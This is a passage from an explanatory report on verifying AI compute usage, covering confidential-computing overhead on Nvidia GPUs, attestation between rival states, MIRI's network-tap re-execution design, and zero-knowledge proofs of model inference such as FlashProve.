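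| Model | GPUs | Simultaneous requests | Software | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 B200 | 64 | Standard | 39% | *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 B200 | 1 to 32 | Adapted | Under 1% | Same |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 B300 | 128 | Standard | 21% | Yin and Wang |
| Kimi K2.6 | 8 B300 | 32 | Standard | 30% | Verma and Drean |
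| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 B200 | 32 | Adapted | About 3% | *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* |

Much of the loss with standard software comes from idle GPU time. A model generates one token at a time, and the CPU normally prepares the next step while the GPU is still sending back the last token. In confidential mode, the CPU must wait for that transfer to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. The adapted software moves the waiting to a separate thread so the main program can continue. Changing just one setting in the standard software recovered 57 percent of the loss in Yin and Wang's test.

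NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises 98 percent of normal performance for inference with adapted software on B300s. Its results show losses of 1.0 to 7.5 percent across 14 settings, and only two settings reached the advertised figure. The average loss, about 3.9 percent, is still small and roughly matches outside tests of adapted software.

Training can probably benefit from similar changes, but some drawbacks are part of the design. For example, a switch outside the protected area can't add up unencrypted results. Nvidia also turns off detailed timing and profiling tools in confidential mode, because precise timings could leak secrets. This makes it harder for engineers to tell why a training run is slow. It may also hinder verification, since a metering program has to read how much work the GPU has done. If confidential mode hides the relevant counters,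 the program may have to rely on token counts or running time.

### From one GPU to one rack

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on its GPUs with the Hopper generation. A Hopper server with eight GPUs can use a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight to a single tenant. Blackwell's B200 and B300 servers are more flexible. Yin and Wang describe how an operator can divide a B300 server into protected groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. They ran two groups of two GPUs at once, with each group's GPUs hidden from the other. A software bug kept them from testing all eight together, but other teams have since trained models on eight.

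Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's newest system, extends the protected area to a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nvidia calls this the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. According to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*, the system is in production, and cloud companies including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave are adopting Nvidia's confidential computing. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises "near-native performance", but independent measurements don't appear to be available yet. Support on the previous generation's racks is less clear. Supermicro's *Secure AI* advertises confidential computing on the Blackwell GB300 NVL72 rack, but Nvidia's account of its multi-GPU support lists only the eight-GPU servers.

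A cluster is therefore a collection of separate protected areas, joined by InfiniBand or Ethernet. Nvidia sells software that can encrypt the traffic between them at up to 800 gigabits per second. The verifier still has to know that each rack communicates only with other racks that have passed attestation.

On a B300 system, a program outside the protected area controls how the switches route NVLink traffic. Yin and Wang point out that the tenant can't use attestation to check this program or the routes it sets. Nvidia could probably fix this by moving the program into a protected virtual machine.

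In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 methods on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It gave the top rating to providers' billing records and physical inspections. It rated TEEs for checking AI workloads, along with meters built into chips, two levels lower, at "requires R&D". The survey describes GPU TEEs as better suited to limited tasks on one GPU than to full frontier runs. That assessment is partly based on a 2025 source, which said that confidential GPUs couldn't yet work together.

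That technical limit no longer applies, since teams have trained models on eight GPUs in confidential mode and Nvidia sells protected racks of 72 GPUs. The low rating still seems reasonable for frontier runs, because nobody has publicly demonstrated one in confidential mode. The survey also cited the risk of attackers with physical access to the chips, which remains regardless of the system's speed.

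Nvidia's attestation also covers only Nvidia's chips. Google trains its Gemini models on its own accelerators, TPUs, and Amazon rents out its Trainium chip. A verifier would need a separate chain of certificates for each manufacturer. Google says its private AI service runs on TPUs in protected hardware, but that gives little idea of what confidential training would cost. When Google trains its own models on TPUs, an attestation signed with a Google key would be little better evidence than Google's own statement unless outsiders could inspect the hardware.

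### A run on tens of thousands of chips

The imaginary run from the first section used 16,000 chips for 69 days. If the eight-GPU results for full training applied to the whole cluster, confidential mode would add about 8 to 19 days. On a run that costs $350 million, the extra chip time would cost roughly $39 million to $95 million. A developer that owns its data centre would also have to pay this. It has no need to hide data from itself, but the same encryption lets each chip detect altered data, and without it the developer could tamper with messages between attested machines.

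The true figure could be higher, because the eight-GPU tests didn't use the network between servers. Suppose each GPU has to send 20 gigabytes to other servers during a 10-second step. The transfer would take 0.4 seconds over a 400-gigabit network link, which carries 50 gigabytes per second. It would take 2 seconds through the staging area, which typically handles 10 gigabytes per second. If the GPUs couldn't calculate during the transfer, the extra 1.6 seconds alone would make the step 16 percent longer.

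The slowdown from secure hardware is mostly an engineering problem. Yin and Wang raised the speed of transfers to the GPU from 11 to 34 gigabytes per second by running several processes at once. A newer standard called TDISP would let GPUs and network cards exchange data directly inside the protected area, but the B200 system didn't yet support it in mid-2026.

Collecting the attestations should be easy by comparison. NVIDIA is working with the Japanese company Noetra on a site with 27,500 Rubin GPUs. Even if each GPU's report and certificates took up 100 kilobytes, the full set would be less than 3 gigabytes. The verifier could check the reports automatically when the machines start.

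But machines start more than once. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 GPUs, about one every three hours. After many of these, a replacement server would have to pass attestation before it could join the run, and the verifier would have to accept new certificates at any time of day. If the attestation service went offline, thousands of chips could sit idle.

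Restarts may also take longer in confidential mode. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model into a GPU in this mode with standard software, but only 8.4 seconds with a loading program designed for it. A training run has to reload more than the model's weights, but it can spread the work over many GPUs. If confidential mode added five minutes to each of Meta's 419 interruptions, the cluster would lose about 35 hours, or 2.7 percent of the 54 days. Good loading software could make the loss much smaller.

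Older chips are a harder problem, because no software update can give a GPU the secret key that Nvidia builds into newer ones. The A100, from the generation before Hopper, has no confidential mode, yet 10,000 of them running at 40 percent utilisation could reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about three months. Their owners will eventually replace them, but this could take years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Confidential mode is further along, since Nvidia has already sold several generations of chips that support it. Until the older chips are gone, a rule that relied only on attestation would give developers who want to avoid verification a reason to keep them.

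## Checking work when the chips themselves are not trusted

Newer chips would give a domestic regulator more attestations to check, but a state checking a rival's attestations would still have to trust chips that the rival owns and perhaps made. Researchers who work on treaties have therefore looked for ways to check a computation without trusting the chips that did it. Most of their proposals rely on re-execution, in which the verifier picks some of the declared work at random and has it repeated on other machines to check whether the results match.

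### The case against attestation between rivals

Chipmakers designed TEEs to resist a weaker adversary than a rival state. Gloria Z describes this adversary as a dishonest operator trying to cut corners. Cameras and locked cages can deter a rogue employee in a commercial data centre, but they do little against a state that controls the cameras.

Published research has shown that people with physical access to a machine can defeat the protections of current TEEs. A state could also practise in secret on identical machines and attack the monitored ones only once it had a reliable method.

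Even if nobody could break into the chips, a verifier would still have to trust whoever controls the manufacturer's keys. Anyone with a manufacturer's root key can certify a new attestation key and use it to sign a report about any software, even if the chip supposedly running it doesn't exist. Intel, AMD and Nvidia hold the most important of these keys, and all three are American companies. If China were checking American data centres, it would have to believe that the US government had not pressured any of these companies. If the United States were checking Chinese data centres full of the same chips, it could be more confident about the keys, but China would have physical access to the chips.

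Neither side can verify a finished chip by examining it. A modern GPU has tens of billions of transistors, and researchers have shown that a factory can build in a weakness that is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares the problem to nuclear arms control, where researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

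Attestation is therefore weak evidence between rivals, though it could still add to other evidence. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), by the organisers of a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, similarly says that attestations from inside an adversary's data centre are probably insufficient on their own.

### Open designs, several keys and sealed cases

Supporters of TEEs can answer some of these objections. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish the designs of small security chips, so anyone can check them for mistakes. Manufacturers have put some open designs into products such as Chromebook laptops. Confirming that the factory followed the design is much harder, but Gloria Z expects customer demand to make manufacturing more transparent over time.

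The parties could also divide control of the keys. For example, a report might need signatures from two keys in the chip, one supplied by each side, so that neither could forge a report alone. They could instead derive the key from tiny accidental differences between chips, so that the manufacturer would have no list of keys that could be stolen or handed over. Neither method stops a state from attacking the chips in its own buildings.

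A sealed, tamper-evident case around the chip can make an attack harder and record any attempt to open it. But Cankaya doubts that a case can give full assurance against a highly capable state, because the verifier doesn't know everything that state can do. He would have cameras, sensors or guards monitor the equipment for as long as it is in use.

These objections matter less to a domestic regulator, since a company that buys its chips from Nvidia has no access to Nvidia's keys. For a rule such as the European compute threshold, attestation combined with inspections and penalties might be enough. Rival states probably need a method that works even if the chips produce false reports.

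### Training transcripts

In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training after it had happened. Chips would occasionally record a snapshot of the weights in their memory. The developer would keep a training transcript containing the training data in order, the code and settings, and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. If an inspector found a snapshot on a chip, the developer would have to show which training run it came from. A neutral cluster that both sides trusted could then repeat parts of that run.

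The developer in the first section trained on 15.6 trillion tokens but declared only 4 trillion. If its transcript divides the run into 1,000 equal segments, each segment supposedly covers 4 billion tokens but really covered 15.6 billion. The neutral cluster loads snapshot 500, trains on the declared 4 billion tokens, and compares the result with snapshot 501. The two won't match, because the declared work isn't enough to turn one snapshot into the other.

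The verifier also has to check both ends of the transcript. The first snapshot should contain random numbers from an agreed generator, or the developer could do half the training before the transcript begins. The last snapshot should match the model the developer actually uses.

Repeating one segment of the imaginary run on 16,000 chips would take about 26,500 chip-hours, or a little over a day on a neutral cluster of 1,000 chips. Repeating 30 segments would add 3 percent to the run's computing. The storage is manageable too. To resume training from a snapshot, the cluster needs the weights and the running averages that the training method keeps for each weight, typically about 12 bytes per parameter in total. A snapshot of a model with 405 billion parameters would therefore take up 4.9 terabytes, and 1,000 snapshots would fit on fewer than 200 large hard drives. With more snapshots, the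 segments would be shorter and each check would take less computing.

A similar but cheaper method tests only whether a chip was training at all. *Compute verification might be a very significant part of coordination*, a forum post that credits Shavit, suggests adding a small controller to the circuit board to hash every set of weights sent to the chip. Training changes the weights constantly, so the controller would record a huge number of different hashes, compared with a few thousand at most for a chip that only runs finished models. Manufacturers could add such a controller later in a product's development than they could change the chip itself.

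These proposals still depend on the hardware recording accurately, and rivals doubt that it does. The neutral cluster has the same weakness, because its chips also come from a manufacturer that rivals may not trust.

### MIRI's low-trust design

Cankaya's design for MIRI moves the recording from the chips to the network cables. It also replaces the neutral cluster with three small clusters that check one another. It should work with existing AI chips. The verifier follows these steps:

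1. Guards and sensors ensure that a group of servers can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables.
2. A network tap on each cable copies the traffic, hashes it in batches and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
3. The developer stores the traffic itself, along with a list of what each batch contains, such as the answer to a particular request.
4. At any later time, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choice into the data centre over a one-way link.
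5. The developer gives the three clusters the traffic behind those hashes, as well as the model and settings needed to repeat the work. The clusters are inside the same data centre but are air-gapped, which means that they have no connection to other networks except a few controlled links.
6. One cluster is trusted by the developer's side, another by the verifier and the last by a third party. Each checks the traffic against the hashes and repeats the computation.
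7. If the three clusters agree, a verdict leaves the data centre. If they disagree, nothing leaves and the parties investigate.

The developer's secrets never leave the building, even in encrypted form. If the work passes, the verdict need only contain the hashes that the verifier chose. If it fails, the verdict can identify the suspicious data by its hashes without revealing the data.

The verifier supplies the taps, which read everything that passes through the cables. To check that the taps send out only hashes, the developer puts an optical splitter on their output. The splitter is a piece of glass fibre that divides light between two paths, so the developer and the verifier receive the same signal. The developer calculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and compares them with what the taps sent.

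A rigged tap could still hide a message in the exact timing or colour of its light. The developer therefore passes the hashes through its own device, which converts the light to an electrical signal and back, then resends it at a different time. Another splitter lets the verifier check that this device hasn't changed any hashes. The only components both sides have to trust are simple optical parts, which they can examine under a microscope.

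Cankaya wants the taps to be fixed circuits that nobody can reprogram, because simple devices give attackers fewer openings. This seems sensible now that AI systems are getting good at finding flaws in complicated software. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that its Mythos model had found serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system.

Re-execution needs powerful chips, so the verifier may have to use untrusted GPUs in its own cluster. A small trusted computer would send the inputs to the GPU but withhold the developer's claimed result, so a tampered GPU couldn't simply copy it.

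Some information can still leak. Suppose the verifier secretly programs its cluster to disagree whenever a model has more than a trillion parameters. The clusters would then withhold their verdict, and the verifier could infer that the model exceeds that size. Each deliberate failure can reveal one bit, so Cankaya proposes that the parties agree in advance on how many failures to tolerate.

Cankaya presents the design as a working draft and invites criticism, and several of its parts don't exist yet. He wants the extra equipment to add less than 10 percent to the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent, but these are targets rather than estimates. He works through the steps only for inference, where a few hundred GPUs can form a group that exchanges fairly little data with the outside.

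Thousands of GPUs exchange data constantly during training, so the verifier would have to either treat the whole cluster as one group or tap its much faster internal links. If the verifier treated the cluster as one group, the taps would record the data that go in and the model that comes out, but not the work in between. A training transcript could probably fill this gap if the developer committed to each snapshot as the run progressed.

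### How many samples are enough

Suppose a fraction f of the developer's records are false, and a check always exposes a false record. One randomly chosen record is honest with probability 1 − f. If the verifier picks k records independently, the probability that all of them are honest is (1 − f)^k. The probability of catching at least one false record is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

| Records checked | 10% are false | 1% are false | 0.1% are false |
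|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 96% | 26% | 3% |
| 300 | Almost 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 95% |

As a rule of thumb, a 95 percent chance of detection takes about 3/f samples, where f is the fraction of records that are false. If 0.1 percent are false, a verifier needs about 3,000 samples whether the developer has a million records or a billion. Checking a run therefore takes less computation when it is divided into smaller records. If each record covers one millionth of a run, repeating 3,000 of them takes 0.3 percent of the original computation.

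The verifier may need far less than a 95 percent chance of detecting cheating. Cankaya assumes a covert adversary, which will cheat only if it expects to get away with it. Such an adversary has no reason to cheat if the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught is greater than the gain. If a state would lose ten times as much by being caught as it stood to gain, any probability above 10 percent would be enough. With 0.1 percent of the records false, the verifier could pass that threshold with 106 samples. But a state that thought it was about to win a decisive advantage might accept a much higher chance of being caught.

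A clever cheater would also try to keep f small. In the transcript with 1,000 segments, the developer could declare 999 segments truthfully and hide all 11.6 trillion undeclared tokens in the remaining one. A check of 30 segments would have only a 3 percent chance of finding the lie, even though three-quarters of the training was hidden. The verifier can make this much harder by requiring a commitment to each snapshot as soon as the developer saves it. The dishonest segment would then take far longer than any other, unless the developer had a secret second cluster.

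### Why honest results can differ

Re-execution is straightforward only if honest work gives the same result twice. On GPUs it often doesn't, because computers round numbers after each operation and the order of the operations affects the rounding. Imagine a computer that keeps three significant digits:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 → 1,000 + 4 → 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) → 1,000 + 8 → 1,010

In the first line, the computer rounds away each 4 separately. In the second, the two 4s together are large enough to affect the result.

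A GPU divides a long sum among many cores and then combines their partial sums. The order of the additions depends on the type of chip, the software, the number of GPUs sharing the work and the batch size. An AI service processes several customers' requests together, so the batch size can change from moment to moment.

The differences are tiny at first. But when two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one a language model outputs, and the rest of the answer may then be completely different. In models that send each token through only some of their parameters, rounding can also change which parameters the token goes through. In training, each step starts from the result of the last, so small differences can grow.

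One solution is to accept results that are close enough. DiFR (Karvonen et al., 2025) runs the finished text through the declared model in one pass, which is faster than generating it again, and tests statistically whether that model produced the text. According to Cankaya, this can also reveal whether somebody secretly used a compressed version of the model.

Choosing the tolerance is difficult because honest work will sometimes fail if the tolerance is too strict. If this happened once in every 1,000 checks, an honest developer would have a 95 percent chance of at least one failure in an audit of 3,000 records, the same chance as a developer who had falsified 0.1 percent of its records. The verifier therefore could not treat a single failure as proof of cheating. Cankaya warns that a treaty could collapse if the verifier treated it as proof, but that cheating would be easier if the other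 side could always blame a malfunction. He wants the parties to study false alarms before they rely on the system and to agree on how to investigate each failure.

If the tolerance is too loose, the developer can cheat. For example, it could send a hidden message by choosing between two almost equally likely words, because the check would accept either one as an ordinary rounding difference.

The parties can avoid this trade-off by making the computation deterministic, so that a correct repetition matches to the last digit. Cankaya argues that the developer only has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among GPUs, and the batch size at each step. Of these, only the batch size changes while a model is answering requests. He has written a proof-of-concept program that reproduces the rounding of a small model, Qwen3 4B, without using the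 original type of chip, but he hasn't yet optimised it for speed.

A system called Verde instead fixes the order of operations, so that different Nvidia GPUs give identical results. It uses 32-bit numbers, which are slower than the 8- and 16-bit numbers that developers prefer. More recent work suggests that determinism need not be so slow. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released deterministic software for its V4 model. The software gives the same result whatever the batch size, apparently with little loss of speed.

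### Fingerprinting all the traffic of a data centre

Cankaya and his co-authors also propose a detailed design for a device that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre. They avoid any processor that both sides would have to trust. One reason is a 2026 survey of ways to verify how chips are made, in which Ilhan and colleagues concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

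Hashing alone wouldn't stop a developer from smuggling out the results of hidden work. Every packet of data has a header, and the sender can freely choose some of the values in it. For example, a sender might use port number 5000 to mean "0" and 5001 to mean "1". At 1,000 requests per second, the sender could transmit about 10 megabytes a day this way. The device would replace such numbers with random ones and keep a table so that replies still reach the right place.

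If either side produced the random numbers alone, it could hide a message in them. Each side therefore picks a number and commits to it before either number is revealed. The device combines the two numbers, so neither side can control the result. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because a sender could otherwise encode a message in the gaps between them.

The hashes could reveal secrets too. Many AI services send their answers one token at a time, and a model may have a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable format, the verifier could hash every token in the vocabulary and compare the results to work out the answer. Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending at least ten tokens together or calculating each hash over about 100 packets.

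The device exists only as a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. The evidence that real hardware could keep up comes from separate components. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans packet headers at 100 gigabits per second, and Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a programmable chip costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits per second using 13 percent of its circuits.

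That should be fast enough for the traffic they expect. They assume a data centre with 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, with every token in its own 200-byte message:

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 = 4 × 10^10 bytes per second = 320 gigabits per second

Storing a year of this traffic would take 1,260 petabytes, or about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. This is estimated to be less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre. The true figure should be much lower, because the developer could compress the data and put more tokens in each message.

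The largest remaining leak is in the answers themselves. With a check that tolerates rounding differences, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a developer could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. In a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, this adds up to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leave the data centre in 2.3 days, hidden in ordinary-looking answers. This worst case assumes that every GPU is busy and the developer controls every answer. Deterministic re-execution could remove most of the leak. A developer that disguised messages as hardware failures could send only about 1,200 bits a day, so sending the same model would take millions of years.

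The device can detect the results of hidden work as they leave the data centre, but not the work itself. A developer might train an undeclared model and use it inside the same data centre to help with research, sending out only a few short conclusions. The verifier would also need compute accounting to find such work, and guards and sensors to make sure no other connection existed.

### Early hardware tests

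Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 GPUs. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the work as under way but gives no results. The company is also working on packet hashing, ways to wipe a machine's memory, and power measurements that could help reveal undeclared work.

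Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. According to Amodo, a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the results even when they are bad. This should be particularly useful, because a laboratory demonstration with a cooperative developer would be weak evidence of how the system performs against a state.

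For compute thresholds, one of the most important tests is whether optical splitters work on the fast links inside a training cluster. A splitter sends only part of the light to each output, and a weaker signal is harder to read correctly at high speed. Cankaya reports that Amodo is studying this problem. If splitters work at these speeds, verifiers could sample the traffic between GPUs during training without waiting for new chips.

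## Zero-knowledge proofs of AI computations and their measured cost

Re-execution means the verifier doesn't have to trust the developer's chips, but someone has to repeat part of the work on machines that handle the model's weights. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer does the extra work itself and produces a file that anyone can check on an ordinary computer, without seeing the weights or visiting the building. For a very large language model, the best published system needs roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the same text with the model normally takes. That system covers only the use of a finished model, and training is much harder to prove.

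### What such a proof guarantees

The developer is the prover, the party that makes the proof. The statement it proves has a public part and a hidden part. For example, the developer could prove that it knows a set of weights that matches a given commitment and produces a given answer to a given question. The commitment, question and answer are public, and the weights are hidden.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines the properties that a zero-knowledge proof needs. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. Soundness means that a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing about the hidden data except that the statement is true.

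*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system for language models from the company MoonMath.ai and puts the error at 2^−103, or about 1 in 10^31. Figures like this hold only if nobody can break the hash function the system uses.

Encryption keeps data from people who don't have the key, but it doesn't stop a developer from encrypting a false figure, and a verifier who gets the key can read all the data. A verifier can check a zero-knowledge proof without decrypting anything.

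An attestation supports a claim only as long as nobody has extracted the chip's signing key. A zero-knowledge proof contains no manufacturer's signature, so there is no such key to steal, and if a chip miscalculates, its proof will almost certainly fail. The verifier still has to trust the mathematics and its own checking software, and to know that the commitment belongs to the right model.

### A neural network as a list of equations

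Suppose a tiny model has two inputs, 4 and 1, and two weights, 2 and −3. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results, and replaces any negative total with zero:

a = 2 × 4 = 8

b = −3 × 1 = −3

s = a + b = 5

output = max(s, 0) = 5

The full record of intermediate values is called the trace. The developer claims to know weights and a trace for which all these equations hold. A verifier with the trace could check the equations one by one, but it would see the weights and do as much computation as running the model took. A proof system has to combine billions of equations into a few checks that reveal nothing about the weights or the trace.

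### Freivalds' check

Most of the arithmetic in a language model comes from multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. In 1977, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check such a product without repeating it. Suppose the developer claims that multiplying A by B gives C, where semicolons separate the rows:

A = [1, 2; 3, 4]

B = [5, 6; 7, 8]

C = [19, 22; 43, 50]

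The verifier picks two random numbers, say r = (2, 5). It multiplies B by r, and then A by the result:

Br = (5×2 + 6×5, 7×2 + 8×5) = (40, 54)

A(Br) = (1×40 + 2×54, 3×40 + 4×54) = (148, 336)

It then multiplies C by r directly:

Cr = (19×2 + 22×5, 43×2 + 50×5) = (148, 336)

The two results match. If the developer had written 51 instead of 50, the last line would have given 341 instead of 336. The verifier would miss that error only if the second random number were zero. More generally, if the verifier draws each number from about two billion possibilities and calculates modulo a prime of that size, a wrong matrix has at most a one in two billion chance of passing.

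Multiplying two n × n matrices by the usual method takes n^3 multiplications, while the check takes 3n^2. When n = 2, the check takes more multiplications than the usual method, 12 compared with 8. When n = 10,000, it takes 3 × 10^8 instead of 10^12, which is more than 3,000 times fewer.

The developer has to commit to C before it knows r. If it knew that r was (2, 5), it could change the second row of C from 43 and 50 to 48 and 48. The check would still give 336, because 48×2 + 48×5 = 336.

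### The sum-check protocol

Freivalds' check still requires the verifier to see all three matrices. The sum-check protocol, from the early 1990s, removes this requirement. It lets a prover convince a verifier of the sum of a long hidden list that the prover has already committed to.

Take the list 3, 5, 2, 7, which adds up to 17. The prover labels the four positions (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) and finds a formula that gives the right number at each one:

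f(x, y) = 3 + 2x − y + 3xy

The formula also has values at points that aren't in the list, and the protocol makes use of these.

1. The prover adds up the formula over both values of y and sends the result, g(x) = f(x,0) + f(x,1) = 5 + 7x. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 5 + 12 = 17.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 4, and calculates g(4) = 33.
3. The prover sends h(y) = f(4,y) = 11 + 11y. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 11 + 22 = 33.
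4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 3, and calculates h(3) = 44. The prover then has to show that f(4,3) really is 44.

Suppose the prover falsely claims a sum of 18. It must then send a different line in the first step, such as 5 + 8x, so that the two values add up to 18. But two different lines cross at most once, and these two cross at x = 0. At x = 4, the false line gives 37 instead of 33, so the prover must defend another false number. This continues until the last step, where the prover must open its commitment at the point (4,3). A special kind of commitment lets it do this without revealing the list.

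Each round halves the problem, so a list of a billion numbers takes 30 rounds. The same idea works for a matrix product C = AB because each entry of C is a sum of entries of A times entries of B. A claim about C at one random point becomes a claim about A and B at one random point each. According to Solberg, the computer scientist Justin Thaler showed in 2013 how to keep the prover's work proportional to the size of the matrices, which for large matrices is far less work than the multiplication itself.

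The prover works backwards through the model from the last layer. At each layer, it turns a claim about the output into claims about the layer's weights and its input, which is the output of the layer before. The process ends at the prompt, which the verifier already knows.

In practice, the prover replaces the verifier's random numbers with a hash of everything it has sent so far, which is called the Fiat–Shamir method. The prover can then make the whole proof alone, and anybody can check it later.

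Lines such as 5 + 7x also reveal a little about the hidden list. A zero-knowledge version masks these lines with random numbers. Solberg's system omits the masking, so each proof reveals a few values from the trace. He calculates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a developer's secret weights, and he recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public.

### Lookup tables

Sum-check handles addition and multiplication well, but language models also use exponentials, divisions and square roots. Most provers handle these with a lookup table that lists every allowed input and its correct output. The prover then only has to show that each input-output pair in its trace appears in the table.

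Suppose the table contains 0, 1, 4 and 9, and the trace uses 4, 1 and 4. The prover commits to how often it used each entry: zero times, once, twice and zero times. The verifier picks a random number, say 6, and both sides of this equation have to agree:

1/(6−4) + 1/(6−1) + 1/(6−4) = 1/(6−1) + 2/(6−4) = 1.2

The left side has one term for each use, and the right side has one term for each table entry, multiplied by that entry's count. If the trace contained a 5, the left side would include 1/(6−5), and counts chosen in advance would be unlikely to make the two sides equal. Both sums can be verified with sum-check.

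Solberg counts about 700 billion lookups for a text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion parameters. His system does its arithmetic modulo a prime of about two billion. If a false value appeared exactly that many times, its count would wrap round to zero and the check would miss it. To prevent this, he splits the lookups into groups of at most about one billion.

### Why most systems use integers

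These methods work on whole numbers modulo a prime, but AI chips use floating-point numbers and round after almost every operation. A prover could describe each rounding with extra equations, but this would make the proof much larger. The same floating-point computation, run honestly, can also give different results on different machines, so there may be no single correct result to prove.

Most developers of proof systems therefore first convert the model to integers. With a scale of 256, for example, a weight of 0.73 becomes 187. The conversion also fixes every rounding rule, so each prompt has exactly one correct result.

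The integers must not grow too large for the prime. Modulo 101, the product 10 × 11 = 110 becomes 9, so a dishonest prover could claim 9 as the answer. zkLLM, a system from 2024, uses a prime so large that no value in the model can reach it, but arithmetic with such large numbers is slow. Solberg uses a smaller prime that suits a GPU better. However, the sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach a quarter of that prime, so he has to prove that values stay within limits throughout the model.

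The integer version is also a slightly different model. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model, ranks the same next token as most likely as the ordinary version does at 86.3 percent of positions. On standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, his versions of two similar models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. An exact comparison would reveal the difference even though a user might not notice it.

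### From 81 million parameters to 400 billion

In 2024, a system called ZKML took about an hour to prove one run of a language model with 81 million parameters. It translated the model into equations for a general-purpose proof system. zkLLM, also from 2024, used sum-check for the matrix products and its own lookup method for most of the rest of the computation. It proved a run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. In 2025, zkGPT took about 22 seconds on a CPU to prove a run of GPT-2, which is roughly the same size as the model ZKML used.

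The next table compares zkLLM with two systems from November 2026, Solberg's Sable and FlashProve. Anthropic built FlashProve with collaborators at MIT, the Swiss university EPFL and the company StarkWare.

| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 13 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters | 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion |
| Length of text | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
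| Proving time | Under 15 minutes | 92.5 seconds | About 9 seconds on average, in batches of 24 |
| Proof size | Under 0.2 MB | 141 MB | 19 MB |
| Hardware | One A100 GPU | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | One H100 GPU |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

Per parameter and token, Solberg's system is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, partly because it runs on a newer GPU and doesn't hide the weights. Both new systems produce much larger proofs than zkLLM, mainly because they build their commitments from hashes. zkLLM's commitments are more compact, but a large quantum computer could break the mathematics behind them.

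A prover can also shrink a large proof through recursion, which means proving that it has checked the proof. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) splits a model into small pieces, proves each one, and merges the proofs until only one remains. The design is meant to handle DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The final proof is the same size for any model, but the prover still has to prove every piece.

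### How FlashProve works

The provider of an AI service begins by converting the model to integers and committing to its weights. This takes about 39 minutes for Llama 4 Maverick, the Meta model Anthropic tested, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Customers download the commitment, a 6.5 MB file. The commitment can hide the weights for only a limited number of proofs, enough for about 16 million requests, and then the provider has to make a new one.

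The provider then answers requests at normal speed with its usual software. Afterwards, the prover runs the integer version on the same text and makes the proof. It loads the weights one layer at a time, so a single 80 GB GPU is enough if the host computer has nearly 300 GB of memory. A customer could receive a falsified answer well before the check exposes it, as Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) points out.

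Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the prover has to do arithmetic only for those parameters. This is a large part of why FlashProve can handle a model with 400 billion parameters at all.

Checking one proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads, or 21 seconds on one, which is acceptable for an auditor but slow for a chatbot user. Rerunning the model on 1,024 tokens would take about 3.3 × 10^13 operations, or 11 minutes on a CPU core that performs 5 × 10^10 per second. Checking the proof on one thread of the same core is therefore about 30 times faster than rerunning the model, and the auditor doesn't need the weights.

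### What a FlashProve proof leaves open

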